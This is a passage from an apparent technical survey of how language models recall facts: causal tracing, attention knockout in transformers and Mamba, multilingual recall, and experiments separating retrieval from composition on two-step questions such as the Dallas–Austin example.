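The location of recall also varies between models. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each on 100 facts it completed correctly. When they repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

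A second test, called severing, seemed to contradict this. It restores the subject's vector in the corrupted run while holding the outputs of either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values. If the recovered probability disappears, the restored vector's effect depended on those outputs. Choe and colleagues severed each kind of component in the layers where its effects were most concentrated.

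| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Attention hardly matters in Qwen by this test. Choe and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that information can bypass a blocked attention layer but not a blocked MLP. The test's starting point may also matter, because the restored vector already includes whatever attention had brought to the subject by then, so corrupting attention afterwards does little damage.

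To settle the question, they zeroed the outputs of attention or the MLPs at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and measured the effect on a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also counts tokens close in meaning, such as "bike" for "bicycle". Removing early attention now lowered the rate substantially in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B the rate depended mainly on early MLPs.

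Choe and colleagues consider this the more reliable test of attention, but it changed both the intervention and the measure, so it can't show exactly why the earlier tests disagreed. The test also doesn't show that Qwen's attention weights store the facts, because early attention may supply something about the subject that the MLPs need to look the facts up. The 84% loss from severing MLPs suggests that Qwen relies on them too.

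A model's family does not reliably predict which components it depends on for recall. Llama-3.2-3B resembled Qwen in the zeroing test, although the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models depended on early MLPs. In GPT-2 Large, early attention contributed noticeably to restoration. Choe and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the difference between families. The difference persisted with one-token subjects, and neither MLP width, the number or type of attention heads, nor vocabulary size explained it.

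The advice to target attention more than MLPs when editing facts in Qwen models needs to be tested with editing experiments, because Hase and colleagues found that the location of recall in GPT-J didn't predict where edits would work.

### Knockout in Mamba

Mamba models use recurrent layers instead of attention, and their running state partly decays at every token. Endy and colleagues could still apply knockout, because the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ in such a layer can be written as a weight,

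$$M_{i,j} = Q_i\, H_{i,j}\, K_j$$

where $Q_i$ and $K_j$ act somewhat like a query and a key, and $H_{i,j}$ is the decay accumulated between the two positions. Setting $M_{i,j}$ to zero blocks the connection. There is no softmax, so the other weights stay as they were, which avoids the rescaling problem in transformers.

On 672 facts that all the compared models completed correctly, blocking information flow from the subject to the last position in the middle-to-late layers clearly damaged recall in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, as it did in GPT-2. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the Mamba state had nearly the same effect as blocking all of it, which makes sense because the information has to survive several tokens.

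The other connections behaved differently. GPT-2 depended on the relation mainly in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it in later layers and lacked GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position. Surprisingly, stopping the last position from using its own input in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this result, but it suggests that a knockout can do more than remove information.

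The size of the window can also distort comparisons between small and large models. A window of nine layers covers 37.5% of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, and blocking it did far more damage there than in the larger models. With narrower windows, the small model's results were more like those of the others.

### Knockout in other languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts in English and ten other languages. Two of the three models it covers, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters and EuroLLM with 9 billion, generate text the same way as GPT-2. The third, mT5, uses a separate network to read the prompt.

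In EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, blocking the subject did the most damage in the later layers, and the pattern was fairly similar across languages. Blocking the tokens outside the subject did damage at two points in EuroLLM and mT5, one early and one late, so the relation didn't simply arrive before the subject. Causal tracing found no early MLP peak at the subject in XGLM, even for English prompts.

The last step also differed. For most languages, the MLPs at the last position in XGLM and EuroLLM often promoted the answer before attention did. In English, attention dominated, as it had in GPT-2 XL. The route to an answer can therefore depend on the language of the question, even within one model.

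*Paths Not Taken* gives a possible reason. When Llama-3.2-3B answered non-English prompts correctly, the English answer usually ranked highest around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last few layers. MLPs in layers 22 to 27 did most of the conversion from English to the prompt's language. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the model had the right English word in the middle layers but failed to convert it. These errors happened after the model had recalled the fact, so they don't mean it lacked the fact.

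Fierro and colleagues found a similar separation by moving the vector at the last position from an English run into a run in another language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, this vector encoded which relation to look up before it encoded the language of the answer. The subject's representation was largely independent of language.

### An attempt to explain recall neuron by neuron

All these experiments treat a whole layer, or at least a whole MLP, as one unit. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how individual neurons in early MLPs look up a fact. They chose a simple case, how Pythia-2.8b recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the answer was always baseball, basketball or American football.

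"Fact Finding" greatly simplified the circuit that recalls an athlete's sport. For names of two tokens, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combination into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Removing the later attention layers at this stage did little harm. But the paper could not explain what the neurons in those five MLPs were doing.

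Nanda and colleagues tested whether the first few MLPs give each full name a distinctive code, without any information about sports, and the later ones look up the sport for that code. They rejected the strong version of this hypothesis but couldn't rule out that it was partly true. Under the strong version, a classifier reading the vectors during the coding stage should do no better than chance, but its accuracy rose gradually through layers 2 to 4. The layers weren't doing the same job in parallel either, because cutting the connections between them disrupted the result.

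The researchers largely gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. They attribute this to memorized facts having little structure to discover. Nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so a network can store the link in any arrangement of weights that works, including one spread over thousands of neurons that are also used for other facts. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it outputs.

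The attempt covered only one relation in one model. It tried to explain how about 50,000 neurons (five MLP layers of about 10,000 each) recall the sports of 1,500 people. With so few facts relative to neurons, many different accounts could fit the data. The attempt is evidence that neuron-level explanations of recall are hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exist.

### From one small model to another

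If blocking information from "France" to "is" in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J makes "Paris" unlikely, it is reasonable to expect a similar drop somewhere in the middle or upper layers of an untested 4-billion-parameter model, because the same effect appeared in GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Mamba and the multilingual models. The layer numbers don't carry over, and neither does the claim that early MLPs do the enriching, which didn't hold even across two sizes of Llama. It is also unsafe to assume that the relation and subject arrive in the same order.

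The agreement about the subject also covers a narrow range of prompts and models. These studies mostly used short statements that the model completed correctly, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. A wrong answer, a longer question or a much larger model could involve a different route.

Checking a model of this size takes little compute. With 100 facts and 32 window positions, a knockout curve takes 3,200 short runs, plus 100 intact ones. The window should cover the same share of the layers as in the original study. Zeroing early attention and early MLPs separately would show which of them the new model depends on. If a knockout has almost no effect, repeating it with the other components frozen can show whether self-repair is hiding an effect.

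## What it means to retrieve an answer or to compose it

Attention maps, influence scores and knockout can't show whether a model linked Dallas directly to Austin or computed Texas in between. To tell these apart, researchers need definitions precise enough that some experiment would give a different result for each.

### Definitions that an experiment can test

A model composes an answer if it computes an intermediate value, and replacing that value inside the model changes the answer as the second step predicts. Write $s$ for the subject and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two relations. The intermediate value is $b = r_1(s)$, and the answer is $r_2(b)$. The experimenter finds the vectors that hold $b$, puts in vectors that hold another value $b'$, and lets the model finish. For a composed answer,

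$$r_2(b) \;\longrightarrow\; r_2(b')$$

If California replaces Texas, the answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". It isn't enough for "Austin" to become less probable, because almost any damage to the vector could cause that.

The new vector must not already contain the new answer. A vector from "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" may contain "Sacramento" as well as California, so the model could output "Sacramento" without taking a second step. "The governor of the state containing Oakland is" is a safer source, because completing it requires identifying California but not its capital. The same California vector should also work with other second steps, such as changing the model's answer to "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

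The model must also have computed the intermediate value. Replacing information about "capital" with information about "currency" changes the answer from "Paris" to "the euro", but this doesn't meet the requirement because "capital" was already in the prompt.

A model retrieves an answer if the answer depends on a stored link between the specific subject, relation and attribute, and the model doesn't compute an intermediate value to reach it. Experimenters can easily test the dependence by changing the subject or the relation. It is harder to show that there is no intermediate value, because an experimenter who doesn't find one may have looked in the wrong layer or position.

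Another test is to edit the weights so that the model completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Houston". The answer to the Dallas question should then change to "Houston" if the model composes it, and remain "Austin" if the model retrieves it. A changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one, since the edit may simply have missed the layers that handle the second step.

### Copying, reciting and guessing

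A model can also give the right answer without using any stored fact about the subject.

| Route | Example | A change that should alter the answer | A change that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The capital of France is → Paris | Another country | Different wording |
| Composition | The capital of the state containing Dallas is → Austin | California in place of the internal Texas | The internal Texas from a question about Houston |
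| Copying | iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by → Google | Another company in the first sentence | Another product in both sentences |
| Recitation | To be, or not to → be | Different wording | A different topic earlier in the text |
| Surface cue | Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of → Italy | A Korean-sounding name | An invented Italian-sounding name |

"The capital of France is" is a poor prompt for distinguishing retrieval from recitation, because the completed sentence probably appears verbatim in many training texts. A model that has only memorised that sentence should fail to complete "The French government has its seat in the city of". But this fact is so common that the model may have memorised several wordings of it.

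Long passages give clearer cases of recitation. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 20 billion parameters 512 tokens from a book. They kept only the passages for which the model reproduced every word of the next 40 tokens in order. These passages differed between models, so ruling out recitation requires checking the model under study.

Guessing from a name is harder to detect because it can give the right answer for real people. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) describes how models trained to predict nationality learn which character patterns go with which nationality and apply them to new names. A name like "Lee" is a weak cue because it is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, but "Giuseppe Angeli" is enough for a model to answer "Italy" without any knowledge of the man.

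### Different routes leave different traces

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested whether such answers look different inside the model. They worked with GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, and sorted the models' predictions into four groups:

- Exact recall: correct answers about well-known subjects, with over 1,000 Wikipedia page views. The answer had to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings, with no sign of a surface cue.
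- Surface cues: answers about invented names that were equally stable across wordings. GPT-2 XL gave "Japan" as the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", who doesn't exist.
- Guesswork: answers of the right kind about obscure subjects that reached the top three for only one wording.
- Ordinary text: continuations of Wikipedia sentences that don't state a fact.

To detect cues from names, they asked the model which country or city the name was common in. To detect cues from the wording, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checked whether the same answer came up. For example, "Canada" was a likely answer to "has a citizenship of" whoever the subject was.

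They then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout on each group. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Where causal tracing found the largest effects | Fall in probability with the subject blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | MLPs in middle layers, last subject token | 80% |
| Surface cues | No clear peak | Almost none on average |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last position | 40% |
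| Ordinary text | Late layers, last position | 7% |

Only exact recall had the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported for factual recall in general. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three groups of factual answers in equal parts, the average still had a peak at the last subject token, even though two thirds of the examples came from groups without a clear peak there. An average over many prompts can therefore suggest a mechanism that the model doesn't use for most of them.

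They also checked the 1,209 prompts that Meng et al. and Geva et al. had both used to test GPT-2 XL. The model could have used a surface cue on 510 of them, and about 478 were likely cases of exact recall. The count of 510 is generous, because a name counted as a cue if the answer was among the model's ten best guesses. A model can also have stored a fact that it could guess.

These results strengthen Geva and colleagues' finding about the subject's importance and weaken their finding about the relation's. Blocking the subject did more damage in exact recall (80%) than in their original experiment (60%). Blocking the other tokens in early layers did less damage in exact recall (15% to 45%) than in guesswork (about 50%), so some of the relation's apparent importance may have come from guesses.

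The near-zero average for surface cues combines two opposite effects. Blocking the subject made answers based on the wording more likely and answers based on the name slightly less likely. The second effect was surprisingly small, since the name was the only cue to those answers. Information about the name may have reached the last position through other tokens.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The surface-cue group contains only invented subjects and the exact-recall group only well-known ones, so some of the difference may reflect how familiar the names are. The name filter applied only to people, so the exact-recall group includes the fact that the music genre Shibuya-kei comes from Japan, which a model could easily guess from the name. The patterns also changed when Saynova and colleagues chose low-probability predictions instead of high-probability ones.

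A small classifier trained on the causal-tracing results identified the right group 73% to 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it labelled 52 of 250 cases of exact recall as surface cues. The traces differ clearly between groups on average, but they can't be used to reliably identify how a model produced a single answer.

Whether an answer is right is separate from how the model reached it. Beckmann points out that a model can retrieve a stored link that is false. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in the model's vectors that separate correct answers from wrong ones before the model gives them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a slightly different pattern across layers when a model recalls a wrong fact. We can't tell from either result whether the model retrieved, composed or guessed.

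### When recall competes with copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing a false statement that contradicts a stored fact. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". The true answer won in only 4% of prompts for GPT-2 small and 30% for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

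Ortu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find the heads that favoured one answer over the other. In GPT-2 small, two heads supplied about 70% of the total push toward the true answer, "Apple". Both attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the true answer outscored the false one in about half the prompts. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia had a similar effect.

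Two replications from 2025 make it doubtful that these heads have much to do with facts. The heads seem to suppress copying in general. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the first sentence so that it stated the truth. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have done no harm, but when they multiplied the same attention weights by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time.

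Many of the "recalled" answers were also in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. The subject contained the answer in 29% of Pythia's prompts, and in the rest the intervention still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%. Saynova and colleagues found no subject that contained the answer in the 1,209 prompts used for GPT-2 XL.

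In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, even without the false statement. In the other half, the model may have had no fact to recall. The repeated sentence also encouraged copying. When they turned the second sentence into a question, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads.

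The intervention had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, or disabling the main copying head, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether more heads contribute to the answer in Llama or logits are a poor measure of what its heads do.

### Hard cases

A model can answer a two-step question without a two-step computation. If training texts often mention Dallas and Austin together, the model may have memorised the answer as a single link. Replacing Texas with California then doesn't change the answer from "Austin", so the definitions class it as retrieved, even if a person would work it out in two steps.

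The model may also use both routes at once. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 6 logits. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt gives "Sacramento" a lead of 6, a swing of 12. Replacing only the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California reduces the lead of "Austin" to 3, a swing of 3. By this measure, a quarter of the subject's effect passed through the intermediate value, even though the model still answered "Austin". This fraction describes such a case better than labeling the answer "retrieved" or "composed", but it is rough, because it will be too low if the replacement is too weak and too high if it is too strong.

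"The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" looks like a one-step question, but a model could first retrieve her nationality and then infer the language. This example can't show which it did, because "German" is the word for both. The footballer Pelé is a better choice because his nationality and language have different names. If the model infers Portuguese from Brazil, replacing its internal representation of Brazil with that of Mexico should change the answer to "Spanish". Exceptions such as the novelist Joseph Conrad also help. He was a British citizen whose mother tongue was Polish, so a model that relies on nationality would tend to answer "English".

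A model that guesses from a name can also pass the test for composition. It might turn the spelling of "Giuseppe Angeli" into "Italian name" and then into "Italy". Replacing the intermediate value would change the country as predicted, but the first step relies on a generalisation about names rather than a fact about this person. A composed factual answer also needs a first step that depends on the particular subject. This can be tested with an invented name of the same type.

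Additive recall is not composition, because the heads that support the right answer don't use one another's outputs as input, so there is no intermediate value to replace.

Hochman and colleagues found that most facts take several layers of processing, but this processing does not amount to composition either. Replacing Merkel's half-processed vector with Bill Gates's may change the answer from "German" to "English", but it does so by changing the subject from Merkel to Gates. The processing would count as composition only if the vector held a separate value, such as Germany, that the model could also use to answer other questions.

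Within a single layer, the line between recalling and combining becomes a matter of degree. Beckmann notes that we can describe any multiplication by a weight matrix in two equivalent ways. Each output combines many inputs, or each input triggers a stored row of outputs. He proposes a ratio to measure which description fits better:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $k$. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests that one feature triggers the output. Weights of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4, which suggests combination. The proposal is a sketch, and it concerns single operations, so a composed answer could consist of two high-ratio steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

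The same point complicates a test proposed in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025). One of the paper's hypotheses is that disrupting the components used for recall should leave reasoning intact. That may be true for logic puzzles, but it is unlikely to be true for the Dallas question, because each step is a retrieval.

### From attention to a stored fact

People often read an attention map of "The capital of France is" as evidence of retrieval. Written out, the argument has four steps:

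1. The position of "is" attends to "France".
2. Information therefore came from "France".
3. That information was the attribute, Paris.
4. The model had therefore stored Paris with France and didn't compute it.

In "The capital of France is", a head that attends to "France" may also pick up information about "capital" from that position. To test whether the head uses this information, an experimenter can replace its value vector there with the one from the same position in "The currency of France is". If the head's effect on "Paris" changes, the head was using more than the word "France".

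The attention weight on "France" may also be large only because "France" is an attention sink, as it could be at the start of "France has the capital city of". To test this, the experimenter can keep the attention weights and swap in the value vector for "Malaysia". If the output doesn't change, the head passed on nothing specific to France. In a broader version of this test, Dinh and colleagues swapped all the value vectors between pairs of prompts of equal length, and the models answered as if they had received the other prompt.

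The information that moves between tokens need not be the answer. For example, the heads that Ortu and colleagues studied read "Google" and made "Apple" more likely. Information can also affect the answer by directing what later layers retrieve. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this routing and distinguishes it from content, the knowledge that produces the answer.

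They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent a country is in. They took the difference between the vectors at the end of the prompt for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the directions that encoded the continent in a separate set of countries. They called the remaining direction $r$ and used it to move the vector $h$ to the other country's side:

$$h' = h - 2\alpha r$$

Here $\alpha$ is the distance of $h$ along $r$ from the midpoint between the two countries. Reversing the vector changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. The direction therefore seems to specify which country to look up rather than which continent to output. This evidence is limited because the researchers estimated the continent directions from only six countries and may not have removed all the continent information. In a related test, Llama showed no sustained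 routing effect.

An experimenter can test whether a head carries the attribute by copying its output from a prompt about Malaysia into the prompt about France while freezing all later components. If the logit of "Kuala" rises, the head supplied the answer directly. If the logit rises only when the later components are unfrozen, the head supplied something they used to find the answer.

Even when a head carries the attribute, the model may have computed it earlier. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the words "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas", so early layers could compute Texas and then Austin at the position of "Dallas". A later head would then read "Austin" from that position, just as it might read "Paris" from "France". To rule this out, the experimenter has to look for Texas at "Dallas" and replace it before the head reads from there.

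### From spread-out attention to composition

The reverse argument is that if a map shows "is" attending to many tokens, then information came from all of them, the model combined it in steps, and it therefore composed the answer.

Attention weights averaged over heads can look spread out even when each head attends to a single token, and some of those heads may pass on very little. Spread-out weights therefore don't show that every token contributed. Removing or blocking each token in turn shows which ones mattered.

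A model may have retrieved an answer even if the answer depended on several tokens. Even the prompt "The capital of France is" requires both "capital" and "France", and a name such as "Angela Merkel" adds more tokens. Dependence on many tokens can also be a sign of guessing. In Saynova and colleagues' experiment, tokens outside the subject mattered more for guesswork than for exact recall.

A model can combine information from several tokens without intermediate steps, because their contributions can add up in the final logits. To show that there were steps, an experimenter has to find an intermediate value, replace it, and check whether the answer changes. A model can also compose an answer when attention is concentrated on one token. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, it could work out both Texas and Austin at "Dallas", and "is" could then attend only to that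 token.

### What common observations support

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "is" gives "France" a large attention weight | A head attended to that position | Whether any useful information moved |
| Blocking attention to "France" makes "Paris" less likely | The model needed something from that connection | Whether it was the answer, the subject's identity or a guess from the name |
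| A head reading from "France" raises the logit of "Paris" | The head directly favoured the answer | Whether the model stored or computed it |
| A head attends to "Google" and lowers its logit | The head suppressed copying | Where "Apple" came from |
| Changing a company name earlier in the prompt changes the answer to match | Copying | Whether the model also had the fact stored |
| The answer survives several new wordings | Something other than one memorised sentence | Retrieval, composition or a surface cue |
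| An invented name of the same type gets the same answer | A surface cue was enough | Whether the model also had a fact about the real person |
| Many tokens affect the answer | The answer depended on several parts of the prompt | Whether the contributions added up or formed steps |
| Replacing Texas with California changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Composition, if the new vector didn't contain "Sacramento" | How much of the original answer came by this route |
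| The same replacement leaves "Austin" unchanged | Retrieval, but only weakly | Whether Texas was also held somewhere else |

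## Experiments on two-step questions

If a model answers "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state and then its capital, some internal vector should represent Texas, and replacing Texas with California in that vector should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Papers on two-step questions call the intermediate value, here Texas, the bridge entity. Finding the bridge entity inside a model is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that the answer depended on it, and only some of the experiments tested this.

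### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

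For the first step, they took the vector $x^{\ell}$ at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" after each layer $\ell$ and applied the model's final matrix $W_U$ to it. The recall score is the log-probability that this gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

$$\text{recall}^{\ell} = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

They compared this score with the score for a description of someone else, made by changing the song (to "Thriller") or the relation (to "a plagiarist of"). They counted the first step as a success if the original description scored higher.

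For the second step, they nudged the vector in the direction that raises the recall score fastest. The step counted as a success if this moved the model's predictions closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the success rates at the best layer.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, song changed | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| First step, relation changed | 50% | 63% | 76% |
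| Second step | 50% | 64% | 61% |
| Both steps, song changed | 25% | 46% | No clear increase |
| Both steps, relation changed | 25% | 38% | 43% |

Only the first step improved with model size. But the 71% comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, where the vector can no longer affect later positions. The score there only measures how readily the model would write "Stevie" straight after the song title.

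The figures for both steps together also add little. The two outcomes would coincide in about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts if they were unrelated, and the observed figure is 46%. This estimate is rough because the peaks come from different layers. The second test records only the direction of the change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

The averages do not show how much results differed between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both steps succeeded in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types when the song or other starting entity changed. The same was true of 7 types in the 7-billion-parameter model.

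### Removing questions that a shortcut could answer

The same five researchers designed a test to exclude answers memorised from texts that mention a question's first entity and its answer together. For *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), they searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. The resulting test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions.

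The Dallas question would fail this filter because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. In an older test set about celebrities, 85% of the questions failed a similar check, including all 468 that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country.

Yang and colleagues also removed any question that a model still answered correctly after they replaced the first entity with a generic phrase, such as "the person" for "Scarlett Johansson". They then took the remaining questions for which the model knew both single facts and calculated the share it answered correctly without writing the bridge entity.

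Across 41 models of different sizes and makers, this share averaged about a third of the share on an ordinary test. The best models of 2024 also did poorly, with GPT-4o at 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4%. Yet both scored over 80% when the bridge entity was a country, and only about 6% when it was a year.

The overall scores mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 have a country as the bridge entity. The low overall scores therefore don't show that models rarely combine facts about places, though the evidence that they do so reliably comes from a small set of questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that models learn to combine facts about countries because such facts appear together more often in training.

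### Where each step happens

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a model resolves each step. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. They removed questions that a model still answered correctly when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was left out. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both single facts.

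To read a vector, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt (a list of names with short descriptions) and has the model continue the text. If the continuation names John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding him. The table shows how often this worked for three 32-layer models, with the average layer at which it first worked in brackets.

| Model and outcome | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Right answer at "is" |
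|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, correct | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| Llama 2 7B, wrong | 41% (9.1) | 36% (16.4) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 3 8B, correct | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong | 46% (11.9) | 25% (15.3) | 40% (17.2) |
| Pythia 6.9B, correct | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 6.9B, wrong | 78% (4.9) | 67% (9.2) | 65% (13.6) |

The bridge entity usually appears at "Imagine" in the lower layers, and the answer appears at "is" several layers later. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model resolves the first step early and uses the result for the second. They propose that the model fails when it finishes the first step too late, because the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second.

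The timing supports this clearly in Llama 3 8B, where the bridge entity appeared three layers later in failures than in correct answers. The difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

Patchscopes may also make vectors seem to hold more information than they do. The inserted vector passes through further layers of the model, which could compute "John Lennon" from a vector that held only "the performer of Imagine". This might partly explain the strange result in the table that the vector at "is" yielded the right answer in 40% to 65% of the cases the model had answered wrongly.

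The steps also follow a less clear order at the answer position. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared there at layer 13.5 on average, slightly before the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether models resolve the steps in layer order.

### Giving the second step more layers

If the model fails because it runs out of layers, it should do better when it can use its lower layers again. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a vector from a higher layer, say layer 20, and reran the prompt with that vector placed at the same position in a lower layer, say layer 5. The model then processed it through layers 6 to 31 as usual.

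They tried many pairs of layers and counted a failure as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. Patching at "Imagine" repaired 41% of failures in Llama 2 7B, 39% in Llama 3 8B and 66% in Pythia 6.9B. Patching at "is" repaired 42%, 47% and 56%.

A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of layers, so the search had many chances to correct each failure. A useful comparison would be how often the same search produces some other plausible name, such as another musician's spouse. The repairs show that many failures weren't due to missing knowledge, but not that the model would have composed the answer by itself with more layers.

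*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied a harder word order, "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In Biran and colleagues' prompts, both relations come before the first entity, so the vector at that entity can already include them. Here "spouse" comes after "mother", so causal masking prevents the vector at "mother" from including it. That vector is therefore the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and in the upper layers it promotes "Maria", the bridge entity.

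They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people and compared three candidate answers. The model favoured the right answer ("Leopold" in this example) in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the first person's own spouse in 5.3%. So in many failures, the model had found the bridge entity but gave it as the answer.

Yu and colleagues traced these errors to information that the last position read from "mother" around layer 28, which left only the top few layers to get from Maria to Leopold. Those layers raised the logit of "Leopold" somewhat, but the information from "mother" raised the logit of "Maria" more. This partly agrees with Biran and colleagues, though here the second step is too weak to overcome the wrong answer rather than missing altogether.

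Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer attend to vectors from higher layers. They first trained small models from scratch to add numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy without back attention and 93.8% with it, slightly above a two-layer model's 92.5%.

They then added it to layer 6 of existing models and trained the new connections. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions rose from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The original models didn't get this extra training, so some of the gain may come from training on the task. But in the Mozart example, the last position did learn to read from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as the explanation predicts.

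### The Dallas question as a feature attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers looked for the bridge entity among a model's internal features, which are directions with a recognizable meaning. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to map the influence of these features on one another:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.
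2. Run the prompt through the original model and record its attention weights and normalization factors.
3. Replace the MLPs with the features, hold the recorded values fixed, and add error terms wherever the imitation differs from the original.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, remove the weak links, and group features with similar meanings.

With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effects are linear. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and the connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

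$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature gets 3.0 from Texas features, 1.5 from "say a capital" features and 1.0 directly from Dallas features. Its total input is 5.5, of which the direct route supplies 1.0.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

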